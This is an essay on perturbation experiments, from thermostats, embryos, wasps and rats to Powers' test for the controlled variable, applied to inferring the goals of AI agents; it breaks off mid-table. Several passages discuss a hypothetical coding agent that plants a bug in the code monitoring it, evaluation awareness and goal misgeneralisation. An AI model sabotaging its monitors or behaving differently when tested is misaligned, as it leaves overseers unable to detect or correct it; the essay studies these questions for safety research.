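# What perturbation experiments on organisms teach about inferring the goals of AI systems

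## What a goal is and how a disturbance can reveal it

In a perturbation experiment, researchers change an agent's surroundings or body and record how its behaviour responds. An agent here is anything that acts, such as an animal, a person, a device or a computer program. Biologists use these experiments to find out what goals an organism has, and AI researchers now run similar ones on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

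They do this because the same behaviour can serve different goals. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone ringing a doorbell. The caller may be hoping to see Aunt Mary, canvassing for an election or delivering pamphlets. Watching the caller more closely will not show which. It would help to change something that these callers would respond to differently. If nobody comes to the door, the one with the pamphlets can leave a copy on the mat and go, while the one hoping to see Aunt Mary may well try the back door.

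A *goal* is an outcome that an agent's behaviour serves to bring about or maintain, even when circumstances change. When several goals fit all the observed behaviour equally well, the goal is *unidentifiable* from that behaviour, no matter how long the agent was observed.

### A room at 20 degrees

On a freezing evening, the thermometer in a heated room stays at 20 degrees Celsius. We can't tell from these readings whether the heating system is regulating the temperature. An electric heater with no controls would produce the same readings if its constant output happened to match the heat the room loses through its walls.

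Opening a window is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that would move a variable if the agent did nothing. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of how far the temperature would fall unopposed. Suppose (the figures are invented, but the physics is right) that it is 0 degrees outside, that the room loses 1,000 watts when it is at 20 degrees with the window shut, and that opening the window doubles the rate of loss. All the systems below look the same before the window opens, at 1,000 watts and 20 degrees, but they respond differently once it is open.

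| Heating system | Heat output, window open | Air settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Heater with no controls | 1,000 watts | 10 degrees |
| Boiler that keeps the radiator water at 50 degrees | 1,250 watts | 12.5 degrees |
| Thermostat with a powerful heater | 2,000 watts | 20 degrees |
| Thermostat with a heater that can give at most 1,500 watts | 1,500 watts | 15 degrees |

The boiler doesn't measure the air temperature in the room. But as the air cools, the radiators shed heat faster, the water in them cools too, and the boiler burns more fuel to bring the water back to 50. An observer who watched only the heat output would see it rise soon after the window opened and might conclude that the boiler was regulating the room's temperature. But the room goes cold, and the water temperature is the variable that the system holds steady against the disturbance.

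With the thermostat and the powerful heater, the output rises and the air temperature holds steady. That is good evidence that the air temperature, or something very close to it, is a *controlled variable*, which is a quantity, as the agent senses it, that the agent's actions keep near a particular value despite disturbances. That value, here 20 degrees, is the *reference value*. The thermostat does this through a *feedback loop*, in which an agent's actions change what it senses, and what it senses changes its actions. Cool air at the sensor switches the heater on, the heater warms the air, and the warmer air switches the heater off. A real room would drop slightly below 20 degrees with the window open. The size of the drop depends on the *loop gain*, which is how strongly the loop opposes a deviation. The algebra is covered with the formal test that William Powers built on these ideas.

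An experimenter can miss a goal by using too large a disturbance. The thermostat with the weak heater has the same reference value and the same loop as its neighbour in the table, but the room still drops to 15 degrees because the heater can't offset the disturbance. Anyone who concluded from the cold room that nothing was controlling the temperature would be wrong. A smaller disturbance, such as a window opened by a finger's width, would have shown that the thermostat was controlling it.

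A coincidence in timing can also mislead the experimenter. Suppose the experimenter opens the window at six o'clock, and a timer turns the heating up at six every evening. Heat output rises after the window opens, but the timer caused the rise. The timer is a *confound*, a factor that changes together with the one under study and could explain the result instead. The experimenter can separate the two by opening the window at other hours and leaving it shut at six.

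The evidence so far equally supports "the system keeps the air at 20" and "the system keeps its own sensor at 20". Opening the window cools the air and the sensor together, so repeating that test can't distinguish the two hypotheses. If we then shut the window and put a warm lamp under the sensor, so that the sensor sits 4 degrees above the surrounding air, the heater stays off until the air has fallen to 16 degrees. At that point the sensor reads 20 and the system holds steady. The controlled variable is therefore the sensor's temperature. It is a *proxy*, a variable that an agent tracks in place of the outcome an observer assumed. The occupants, who wanted warm air, had been getting it because the two temperatures usually go together.

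People also work through proxies. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* gives the example of a pilot flying on instruments, who controls the displayed values of pitch, roll and yaw, while what the aircraft itself does is strictly a side effect. The distinction matters to passengers when an instrument is faulty, because the pilot can then keep the displayed values correct while the aircraft flies dangerously.

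In the lamp experiment and every later use of the method, a disturbance tells two candidate goals apart only if it moves one goal's variable without moving the other's in step. An experimenter can think of such a disturbance only after thinking of the rival candidate. For example, an experimenter who didn't suspect the sensor would have had no reason to use a lamp.

An observer can also interfere with the means of controlling a variable rather than with the variable itself. Living things usually have several such means, whereas a thermostat has only its heater. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) gives the example of the brightness of the light that reaches the eye. The iris can narrow, and the person can also look away, turn their head, walk into the shade or put on sunglasses. If blocking one of these responses brings out another, this suggests that the behaviour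 serves the outcome rather than any single movement.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a thermostat with its output wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature falls, the device turns on more cooling and chills the room it was built to warm. Levine argues that an agent would need a model of which mechanism does what to keep succeeding after such rewirings. The claim that the thermostat's goal is to keep its sensor at 20 degrees therefore holds when a window is open, the night is cold or the room is full of guests, but fails when somebody changes the wiring. Every claim about a goal holds over a limited range of disturbances, and an experiment gives direct evidence only for the part of that range it tested.

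The definition doesn't require an agent to be aware of the outcome or to want it, so even a thermostat can have a goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat beliefs similarly in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their example is a bear that hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do when the climate changes.

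### Agents whose goal nobody wrote down

An engineer can open a thermostat's case instead of running the experiment. The dial shows the reference value, and the wiring shows which sensor feeds the switch. An *opaque agent* is one whose internal workings the observer cannot read or cannot yet interpret. Most animals are opaque to the people who study them, and AI systems are surprisingly opaque to the people who build them.

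The rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation is its *policy*. A thermostat's policy fits on one line: heat if the sensor is below 20 degrees, otherwise don't. A language model's policy is encoded in an enormous set of numbers that nobody chose individually. Developers first train the model, a neural network, to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, then train it further to be an assistant. A *language model agent* is such a model using tools over many steps, for instance to browse the web or to write and run code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers a question. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) single out this ability to act directly on the surroundings as the difference between agents and earlier generative models.

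Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The developers specify a *reward function*, a numerical score for each state or outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards actions that score well. (Work on inferring goals from behaviour also uses the term, usually assuming that the agent maximises some reward function unknown to the observer.) Levine cautions that the finished agent's goal is often not simply to maximise the score used in training, especially where the agent ends up in surroundings that differ from those it was trained in.

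A system can learn a different goal from the one it was trained for, as the heated room shows. Suppose a company trains the heating controller by trial and error instead of wiring one. The controller receives readings from a sensor on the wall and another by the bed, and the company scores it on how close the air by the bed stays to 20 degrees. The two sensors agree in all the training rooms, so a controller that keeps the wall sensor at 20 degrees earns exactly the same score as one that keeps the bed sensor there. If the first controller is then installed in a house where a lamp warms the wall sensor, it will hold that sensor accurately at 20 degrees while the air by the bed is only 16. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its behaviour in training looked right.

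For language models, the candidate goals are more numerous and much stranger. Some people predict that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake. Others expect a patchwork of context-dependent habits, and still others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that these predictions share the same justification, which is that a system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards highly. High training scores are therefore weak evidence for any one of these motivations over the others.

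Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the *chain of thought*, which gives developers one way to follow the process. Levine describes that text as often the only means by which even a model's engineers can follow its thinking, and adds that newer models increasingly reason without it. Whether or not a model writes one, researchers can still observe its behaviour and change the surroundings in which it acts.

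### What depends on the answer

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, begin from an imagined discovery. An AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the very code that monitors the agent. This looks like *scheming*, meaning that the agent covertly works against the people who oversee it. But language models do odd things for all sorts of reasons, and the agent may have made a mistake, or may have taken its instructions as a request for the change. (Real incidents of misbehaviour raise the same doubt.)

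If the agent misread an instruction, a clearer one should fix the problem. But if it aims to evade oversight, a clearer instruction won't help, and the company has to ask what else the agent has touched, whether to keep it running, and what in its training produced the aim. Leaving the cause unresolved is also risky. In a companion post on designing such investigations, Gerson and Aditya warn that people will tend to under-react while the ambiguity lasts, even to a true warning.

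The explanations also predict different behavior later, so an experimenter can test them. An agent that misread its instructions should go wrong wherever the wording has the same flaw, including in code unrelated to monitoring. An agent that aims to escape monitoring has no need to break other code. Repairing the bug is a disturbance in the same sense as opening the window, and if the repair blocks this agent's route, it should look for another.

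Before the disturbance, rival hypotheses about an agent's goal may fit its behaviour equally well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post by Mallen and Shlegeris, points out that identical behaviour in training can go with radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated the behaviour. Developers cannot test an agent in every situation it will meet in deployment, but a well-founded belief about its goal would let them predict its behaviour in some of the untested ones.

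A goal alone does not determine what an agent will do, however, because agents act on what they believe. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Somebody who saw only the landing could not tell this drone from one built to block the road. If both flew again with a corrected map, the delivery drone would go to the right address, while the other would still go to the highway.

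Bellot and colleagues make the same point with a constructed medical case. An AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects, and it always aims for the best average result. The system might have learned either of two models of the disease, both of which fit everything an observer could see among ordinary patients. But when a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at a fixed level, the two models favour different treatments. The system's aim is the same under both models, yet the observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

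A thermostat is unusually easy to study this way. It has one controlled variable and one means of acting on it. Its reference value stays the same until somebody turns the dial, and it responds the same way whether an experimenter or the wind opens a window. Experiments with people require more care. According to Mansell and Carey, the surroundings must contain something relevant to the participant's purposes, the experimenter must be able to apply the disturbances or at least measure them, and the measuring must be discreet enough not to become a disturbance itself. An experiment on a language model may fail that last condition in a way that one on a thermostat could not, because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

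*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists even stricter assumptions, taken from theoretical work by Amin and Singh, under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The assumptions are that nothing relevant is hidden, that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments and watch the agent in them. Few animals come close to meeting all of these, yet biologists have learned a good deal about animals' goals. So what must be true of a subject for a disturbance to reveal its goal, and is it true of AI agents?

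## 1890s to 1960s: Disturbed embryos, wasps and geese, and the first definitions of purpose

Long before anyone could say precisely what a goal was, biologists were disturbing animals and embryos to find out what goals they had. In each of four classic experiments, the experimenter made a change that should matter under one explanation of the behaviour but not under another. Engineers and philosophers later tried to define in general terms what such experiments detect. Their definitions had difficulty with a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, though it has no goal, and with a person searching for the Holy Grail, which may not exist.

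### Half an embryo becomes a whole larva

In the 1880s a leading theory held that a fertilised egg contains a plan of the body, and that the embryo's cells share out the plan as they divide. In this theory, each daughter cell receives different material, which mostly determines what it becomes. *Experimental Embryology* (1909) describes such division as "qualitatively unlike". In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux tested the theory by killing one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle. The surviving cell developed into half an embryo, as the theory predicted.

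Hans Driesch tried something similar on sea urchins in 1891, but he separated the two cells and kept both alive. He separated them by shaking the embryos, according to Hörstadius in *Isolation and Transplantation Experiments*. Each cell grew into a complete larva, smaller than normal. If each had held the plan for only half a body, it should have grown into half a larva.

Driesch had changed both the species and the fate of the other cell, and either could have explained why his result differed from Roux's. According to Arizona State University's account, Jesse Francis McClendon settled the matter in 1910 by getting Driesch's result with frog embryos. Roux had therefore been misled by the dead cell, because his needle took away its contribution but left its remains stuck to the survivor.

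Driesch also squeezed embryos under a plate, so that the cells divided in unusual planes and many nuclei ended up in the wrong region. Oxford University Press' *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification* describes how these embryos also developed into normal larvae. Driesch concluded that a cell's position in the whole embryo largely determines what it becomes.

These results make a complete body a good candidate for the goal of development, in the limited sense in which a thermostat has a goal. The larvae came out small, so the outcome the embryos restored was the parts and their arrangement, but not the size. The compensation also has limits. The upper four cells of an eight-cell sea urchin embryo, when isolated, develop into a hollow ball with no gut.

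Driesch came to think that no machine could go on building the whole after being cut in two, and he eventually explained development by *entelechy*, a purposive principle that UNSW Embryology's *Embryology History* traces to Aristotle. But his experiments had ruled out only one mechanism, a plan divided among the cells. Cells that each carry the full instructions and respond to signals from their neighbours would produce the same larvae.

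### A wasp among the pine cones

The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen wanted to know how a female digger wasp finds her way back to her burrow after hunting. While a wasp was inside, he laid a ring of pine cones around the entrance. She came out, flew a few loops over the spot and left. Tinbergen then moved the ring to one side. When the wasp came back, she searched in the middle of the ring, where there was no burrow.

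Moving the ring of pine cones rules out a rival explanation given in a Macmillan biology textbook, that the wasp follows the smell of her nest. If she did, she would have flown straight to the nest, which hadn't moved. But pine cones also smell, and their scent moved with the ring, so the result alone could mean that she steers by the sight of the cones or by their scent. Separating the two requires scentless cones, or pine scent without cones.

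The wasp went to the middle of the ring of pine cones, but nobody concludes that being there was her goal. The best evidence that she was looking for her burrow is what a wasp does once she arrives. In a later experiment on another digger wasp, *Microbembex monodonta*, an entomologist shifted the landmarks during each of five foraging flights. Each time, the wasp went to the wrong place and started to dig, but then kept searching and made trial scrapes in other spots. Reaching the place that the landmarks indicated did not end her search, so going there was a means of finding the burrow.

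### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, touches the egg with the underside of her beak and slowly draws it back. The egg doesn't roll straight, so she moves her beak from side to side to keep it on course. The whole action looks like a single movement under continuous control.

Konrad Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away while the goose was retrieving it. She kept drawing her beak back to the nest as though the egg were still there, but the sideways movements stopped. This showed that only the steering depended on the egg's wobble. In their 1938 paper, *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose*, the steering is the *taxis*, a movement guided by a stimulus, and the pull is the instinctive pattern, which runs to its end once it has begun. In the terms of the heated room, a feedback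 loop corrects the egg's sideways position, but nothing corrects the pull while it is under way.

The goose corrects for a lost egg between pulls. If the egg slips away, the goose returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside and repeats the whole movement. An experimenter who watched only one pull would miss this correction and could wrongly conclude that the pull has no aim. Whether experimenters find a goal can therefore depend on how long they watch after a disturbance.

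A separate question is what the goose is trying to get back into the nest. Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will sit on all sorts of rounded objects, so the goose may be using a cruder proxy than the observer's word "egg" suggests.

### A turn or a place

A rat that has learned a maze runs quickly to the food. Leising and Blaisdell recount that the American psychologist John Watson believed the rat had learned a chain of responses, each set off by a stimulus along the way. Edward Tolman thought it had learned where the food was. Psychologists had worked on the question for 50 years when Gleitman (1963) reviewed it for general readers in *Place-Learning*.

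In a maze shaped like a plus sign, the two theories can predict the same behavior on every training run. Suppose a rat always starts from the south arm and finds food in the west arm. Each time, it turns left and goes west. Starting the rat from the north arm distinguishes the theories, because a left turn now leads east. A rat that learned the turn goes east, while a rat that learned the place turns right and goes west.

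Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish built this contrast into the training in 1946. They started every rat from both ends. According to Hanover College's *Cognitive Psychology*, one group found food by always making the same turn, so the food's location depended on where they started. For the other group, the food stayed in one place, so the correct turn depended on where they started. The second group learned much faster, which is hard to explain if rats learn only turns.

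A trained rat isn't always heading for a place. In later experiments, rats trained from one end and tested once from the other tended to go to the place after moderate training and to make the turn after a lot of it. The finding therefore holds for an animal at one stage of its training, and more practice can change the result even though the running looks the same.

The first experiment in the same series was less well designed. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on a roundabout route, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. About a third of the rats took the path that pointed almost straight at the food, more than chose any other path. But the only light in the room was a 5-watt bulb that shone along the last stretch of the old route. Rats that had learned to head for the light might have chosen the same path,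 so the bulb is a confound, and moving it would have been the obvious next test. AI researchers have since tested game-playing programs in mazes built on the same reasoning.

### The wasp that starts again

The best-known disturbance of an insect's behaviour supposedly showed that the insect had no goal. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside, comes out again and drags the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, the cricket was moved forty times, and the wasp did the same thing each time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is really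 mechanical.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the story back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did the experiment in the 1870s. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated the routine forty times, but on the same pages he described a second colony of the same species whose wasps stopped repeating it after a few trials. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book from 1931, also described a wasp that broke the pattern, studied by the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, but Wooldridge left her out. Keijzer also collects the results of later attempts at the experiment by Gerard Baerends in 1941, Walter Teschner in 1959 and Jane Brockmann in 1985.

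| Experimenter | Wasp | What happened when the prey kept moving |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | One wasp restarted forty times, and Fabre gave up first |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | After a few restarts, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in |
| The Peckhams | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp dragged the prey in after four restarts, on other days after four and seven |
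| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty restarts, then straight in |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four restarts at most |
| Brockmann | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 restarted after all 15 displacements, 10 broke the pattern and took the prey in, 5 gave up searching, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Some wasps do get stuck, and Brockmann's twelve are much better evidence of this than Fabre's one. It is less clear what we can infer from it. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. For them the visit is part of dragging the prey in, and a wasp that skipped it would have to learn a new way of turning. Brockmann thought the repositioning was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that jams in the tunnel if the wasp pulls it in backwards. The restart looks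 pointless to an observer who assumes the visit is only an inspection.

Baerends also disturbed the food supply in the nest, which matters more to a wasp's offspring than the position of prey at the doorstep. *Ammophila* mothers stock several nests over several days. Using artificial plaster nests, Baerends changed the number of caterpillars inside, and the mother adjusted how much food she brought, even the day after a single visit. *Wasp moms manage multiple nests with remarkable memory* describes more recent fieldwork in England, which found that digger wasps keep track of up to nine nests and delay the next feeding when an experimenter has swapped in larger prey. The larva's food supply was the better variable to disturb, because an observer who only moved the prey at the doorstep would have called these animals rigid.

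The rigid version survives in teaching, for instance in NC State University's *Sand Wasps and Fixed Action Patterns*. Keijzer suggests that it appeals both to people who think minds are special and to people who think minds are mechanisms. He adds that an animal seems to stop being an agent once an experimenter can make it repeat itself at will. This effect should probably worry anyone who runs perturbation experiments, because a good experimental set-up tends to give the experimenter full control over the subject's behaviour.

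### Purpose as feedback

By the 1940s many scientists considered "purpose" a disreputable word because it seemed to imply that a future event could cause a present one. Meanwhile, engineers were building machines that chased targets. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had spent part of the war on an anti-aircraft predictor, designed to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their famous essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to that work.

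In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately ignored what is inside it. They called behaviour *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and active behaviour *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense. Although a clock has a purpose for its owner, its running isn't purposeful because it doesn't move towards a final condition.

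They then explained purpose by negative feedback. The difference between the object's position and the goal's position controls the object's next action, which reduces that difference. This explanation doesn't require the future to cause the present, since the torpedo responds to the sound the ship is making now.

A frog's fast strike at a fly is over before a signal from the eye could correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, because signals from the goal must direct it at some time. Both statements can be true if the frog needs to see the fly before the strike but not during it. The same is largely true of the goose's pull. An experimenter can test whether an animal needs signals from the target during a movement by removing or moving the target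 after the movement has begun, as Lorenz and Tinbergen had done five years earlier.

Two of their other examples matter to anyone who infers goals from movement. In the first, a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordination, lifts a glass of water, overcorrects, and spills it in ever wider swings. The patient is using feedback from the goal but still fails to reach it. In the second, a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. An observer who scored each step by whether it pointed at the mouse's present position would think the cat was aiming carelessly.

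The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). The essay defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor remarked that a perfectly static object would then behave whenever things move around it. This is easy to answer, because a static object supplies no energy, so its "behaviour" is not active and cannot be purposeful. His complaint that the essay never defined "correlation" is more serious. Every process ends in some relation to something. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a tree has reached a definite relation to the tree, so why isn't the tree its goal?

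Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. Their main defence was that the only fruitful methods for studying people and animals are those that also work on machines. Taylor answered that purpose involves desire and belief. On his account, people act purposefully when they want something and act because they believe that doing so will get it, even if the belief is as tacit as their trust that a chair will hold.

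This works well for people but poorly for sea urchin embryos. It also doesn't solve the observer's original problem, because another person's desires are no easier to see than their goals. A better way to answer the question about the tree is to move the tree. The stone still rolls down the same path, whereas a torpedo turns when the ship does. A claim about a goal includes what would happen if things were different, so seeing where something ends up once isn't enough to establish it.

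### The marble in the bowl

*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) summarises how three philosophers turned this thought into a definition. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to change its behaviour to suit its target. Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of such a system is that it reaches its goal in a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined two properties that have been used ever since. *Persistence* is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after being pushed off it, as when a torpedo veers towards a passing pod of whales and then resumes its course to the ship. *Plasticity* is the tendency to find such a path from many starting points, as Tolman's second group of rats did when they reached the same food from both ends of the maze.

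Sommerhoff used an example to show why movements alone are not enough to describe behavior. In the version retold in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), a rat that has learned to run through a maze will swim to the food if someone floods the maze. Swimming and running use different muscle movements, so a psychologist who says that the rat is making the same "response" can only mean that it is getting to the same place, which describes the rat by its goal.

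But a marble in a bowl has both properties, and hardly anybody wants to say that it has a goal. The marble returns to the bottom after a push, and it ends up there from any starting point on the side.

Nagel answered that a goal-directed system has several parts that respond to changes in one another, so that when one part deviates, the others compensate. A torpedo's sound receivers, steering mechanism and rudder do this. A marble has no such parts. In 1974 the biologist Ernst Mayr similarly distinguished processes that follow an internal program from those that follow only natural laws. By either criterion, we can correctly conclude that the marble is not goal-directed, but we have to examine a system's internals to apply them, so neither helps with an opaque agent.

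Rosenblueth and colleagues could have excluded the marble by observing it from outside, since it supplies no energy of its own. But that test would not exclude the heater with no controls, which does supply energy and whose room behaves like the marble. If a party warms the room to 23 degrees and the guests then leave, the room drifts back to 20.

A steady push is more informative than a brief one. Suppose the bowl is part of a sphere with a radius of 50 centimetres, and a constant breeze pushes the marble sideways with a tenth of its weight. The marble comes to rest about 5 centimetres from the bottom, a position that the breeze, the marble's weight and the slope fully explain. For the room with the powerful thermostat, the same sort of calculation predicts a sharp drop in temperature when the window opens, but the drop doesn't happen because something is opposing the disturbance. William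 Powers later based his test for the controlled variable on this comparison between the expected effect and the actual one.

This works only after the observer decides where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. If we count the bowl as part of the agent, then the marble and bowl together do oppose the breeze, and a steeper bowl opposes it harder, much as a thermostat with a higher loop gain does. For an animal, the boundary is usually the skin. Where no boundary is obvious, an experimenter can look for a sensor to deceive, as the lamp deceived the thermostat, or block one means and see whether another replaces it. The marble and bowl have no such sensor, so no false signal about where the bottom is will send the marble somewhere else.

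### Goals that are missing or never reached

Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1959. Some people have spent years looking for the philosopher's stone or the Holy Grail. Their behaviour is clearly goal-directed, but no signal from the goal can be guiding them, because the object does not exist. If purpose requires feedback from the goal, they have no purpose. Douglas Ehring later raised a related objection to Nagel's definition, which excludes impossible goals because it requires that the system be able to reach its goal.

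The perturbation experiments had already produced cases like this. When Tinbergen's wasp searched inside the displaced ring, there was no burrow under her to send a signal. She was comparing what she saw with something she had retained from her departure. This suggests repairing the definition by letting the feedback come from whatever the agent senses and placing the standard of comparison inside the agent. The thermostat with the weak heater already works this way. It keeps the heater at full power because its sensor reads below the reference temperature, whether or not anything in the house is at that temperature.

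This is a good reply to Scheffler, but it makes the observer's work harder. The usual sign of a goal is that some variable keeps returning to the same value, and someone seeking the Grail doesn't return anything to a previous value. An experimenter could offer the seeker forgeries. If a convincing one ends the search, the search was for something that passes the seeker's own checks. A series of forgeries, each wrong in a different way, would show what those checks are. Offering birds a variety of round objects works on the same principle.

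Some recent accounts make failure part of the definition. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama's main case is an infant who watches someone hide a toy in a new place but keeps reaching for it where the infant found it before. They treat this error as a conflict among the infant's goals and habits of movement, and still count the infant as goal-directed.

### Putting numbers on persistence and plasticity

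Lee and McShea stopped looking for a definition and tried to measure the two properties. For persistence, they count how often the agent moves towards the goal and correct for chance:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the agent closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so if the agent moved at random. On an open line R is one half, so an agent that moves towards the goal 52 times in 100 has a persistence of 0.04, and one that always does so has a persistence of 1. Walls change R. A bacterium near the edge of a dish may head for the centre only because it has nowhere else to go, and the correction for R is meant to remove that effect.

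To measure plasticity, they plot path length to the goal against starting distance and fit a straight line with slope S. Plasticity is Q = 1/S. An agent that always takes the direct route travels one more unit for every extra unit of starting distance, so its plasticity is 1. If an agent travels two more units for every extra unit of starting distance, its plasticity is 1/2.

Lee and McShea tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant. Persistence was only about 0.04 over most of the channel, because these bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble into a random new direction, and steer only by lengthening the straight runs when the concentration is rising. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line. They also asked a person to search 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one fingertip along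 a grid. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at most distances, and plasticity was 0.18.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. The first claim seems right. The evidence for the second is weaker, since it rests largely on the bacteria scoring low on persistence and high on plasticity while the person scored the opposite way. They acknowledge that scores from such different set-ups are not really comparable. The bacterial plasticity score also counts only the bacteria that reached the line.

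The person's results show that a low score can have causes other than a weak goal. On average, the person could feel the heat only within about 10 centimetres of the source, and persistence was much higher inside that range than outside it. The person wanted to find the source the whole time but didn't know where it was when farther away.

High scores can also mislead. A marble released in a bowl of syrup would creep straight to the bottom from any starting point and score a perfect 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea say that their measures cannot determine whether a system is goal-directed, and that anyone using them must already know where the goal is. In the bacterial experiment, they placed the finish line at an arbitrary point along the channel. The bacteria had no particular tendency to stop there, but the formula still gave a fairly high plasticity for reaching it.

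## From 1960: The test for the controlled variable

Lee and McShea's measures require a known goal, but William Powers devised a way to test a guess about what the goal is. Powers was a control engineer who, according to the magazine The Psychologist, worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War. He read the early feedback theorists' work on living things and decided that he needed to apply feedback differently. In 1960 he and two colleagues published a general feedback theory of human behaviour, and in 1973 he published the book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*.

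The theory is now called *perceptual control theory*. It holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values. An experimenter can use the test without believing this about all behaviour. The test relies only on the fact that, in a feedback loop, a disturbance moves the controlled variable much less than it would if the agent did nothing.

### The steps, tried on two rubber bands

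In *Linear Causation*, Philip Runkel, who explained the theory to social scientists, gives a version of the test adapted from Powers. In outline:

1. Guess a variable that the agent may be controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if the agent did nothing.
3. Apply disturbances of several sizes and in several directions, and measure how far the variable actually moves.
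4. If it moves as far as predicted, reject the guess and start again.
5. If it moves much less, look for whatever is opposing the disturbance and check that it comes from the agent.
6. Find out how the agent could sense the variable, and block that sense. The opposition should stop. Blocking the agent's actions should stop it too.
7. Try rival variables that the same disturbances would also have moved.

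The seventh step isn't on Runkel's list, but he warns in his commentary that an experimenter can easily pick the wrong feature of what the disturbance changed.

Powers liked to demonstrate the test with two rubber bands knotted together. Two people sit at a table with a dot marked on it, and each hooks a finger through one end. One of them, the controller, tries to keep the knot over the dot. The other, the experimenter, slowly moves their own end. Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, explains how to get the prediction for step 2. If the controller's end stays still, the knot moves half as far as the experimenter's end, so a six-inch pull should move it three inches. When the controller is trying to keep the knot over the dot, the same pull hardly moves it, because the controller pulls back just as far the other way.

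The controller might get the same result by watching the experimenter's hand and mirroring it. Runkel uses a piece of cardboard to separate the two explanations. If it hides the hand but not the knot, a person who mirrors the hand should no longer be able to do the task, while a person who controls the knot should carry on as before. Hiding the knot but not the hand should have the opposite effect. Runkel reports that computerised versions of the experiment favour control of the knot, because people need to see the knot and the dot but not the source of the disturbance.

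Runkel considers it a strong clue, but not proof, that someone is controlling the knot if it stays put, since there may be a simpler explanation, such as glue holding it to the table. If the knot moves exactly as far as predicted, he considers that infallible evidence that nobody is controlling it. This is too strong, because once the thermostat with the weak heater reaches its limit, any further cooling has its full effect on the room. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) adds the condition that the disturbance must be of a size and speed the agent can handle. A rejection therefore holds only for the disturbances the experimenter used and the state the agent was in at the time.

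### Why a controlled variable barely moves

In the simplest case, the variable that the agent senses, p, is the sum of the agent's own effect on it, o, and the disturbance, d:

p = o + d

The agent's output is proportional to the gap between the reference value, r, and what the agent senses. The constant of proportionality is the loop gain, G:

o = G(r − p)

Each equation contains the other's result, so we have to solve them together. Putting the second into the first gives p = Gr − Gp + d, and collecting the terms in p gives

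p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Powers and colleagues call the reference and the disturbance the two independent variables of the loop. Together with the gain, they determine everything else in it. Suppose the reference value is 0 and the disturbance is 10. If the agent did nothing, p would be 10.

| Loop gain (G) | Agent's output (o) | Where the variable settles (p) |
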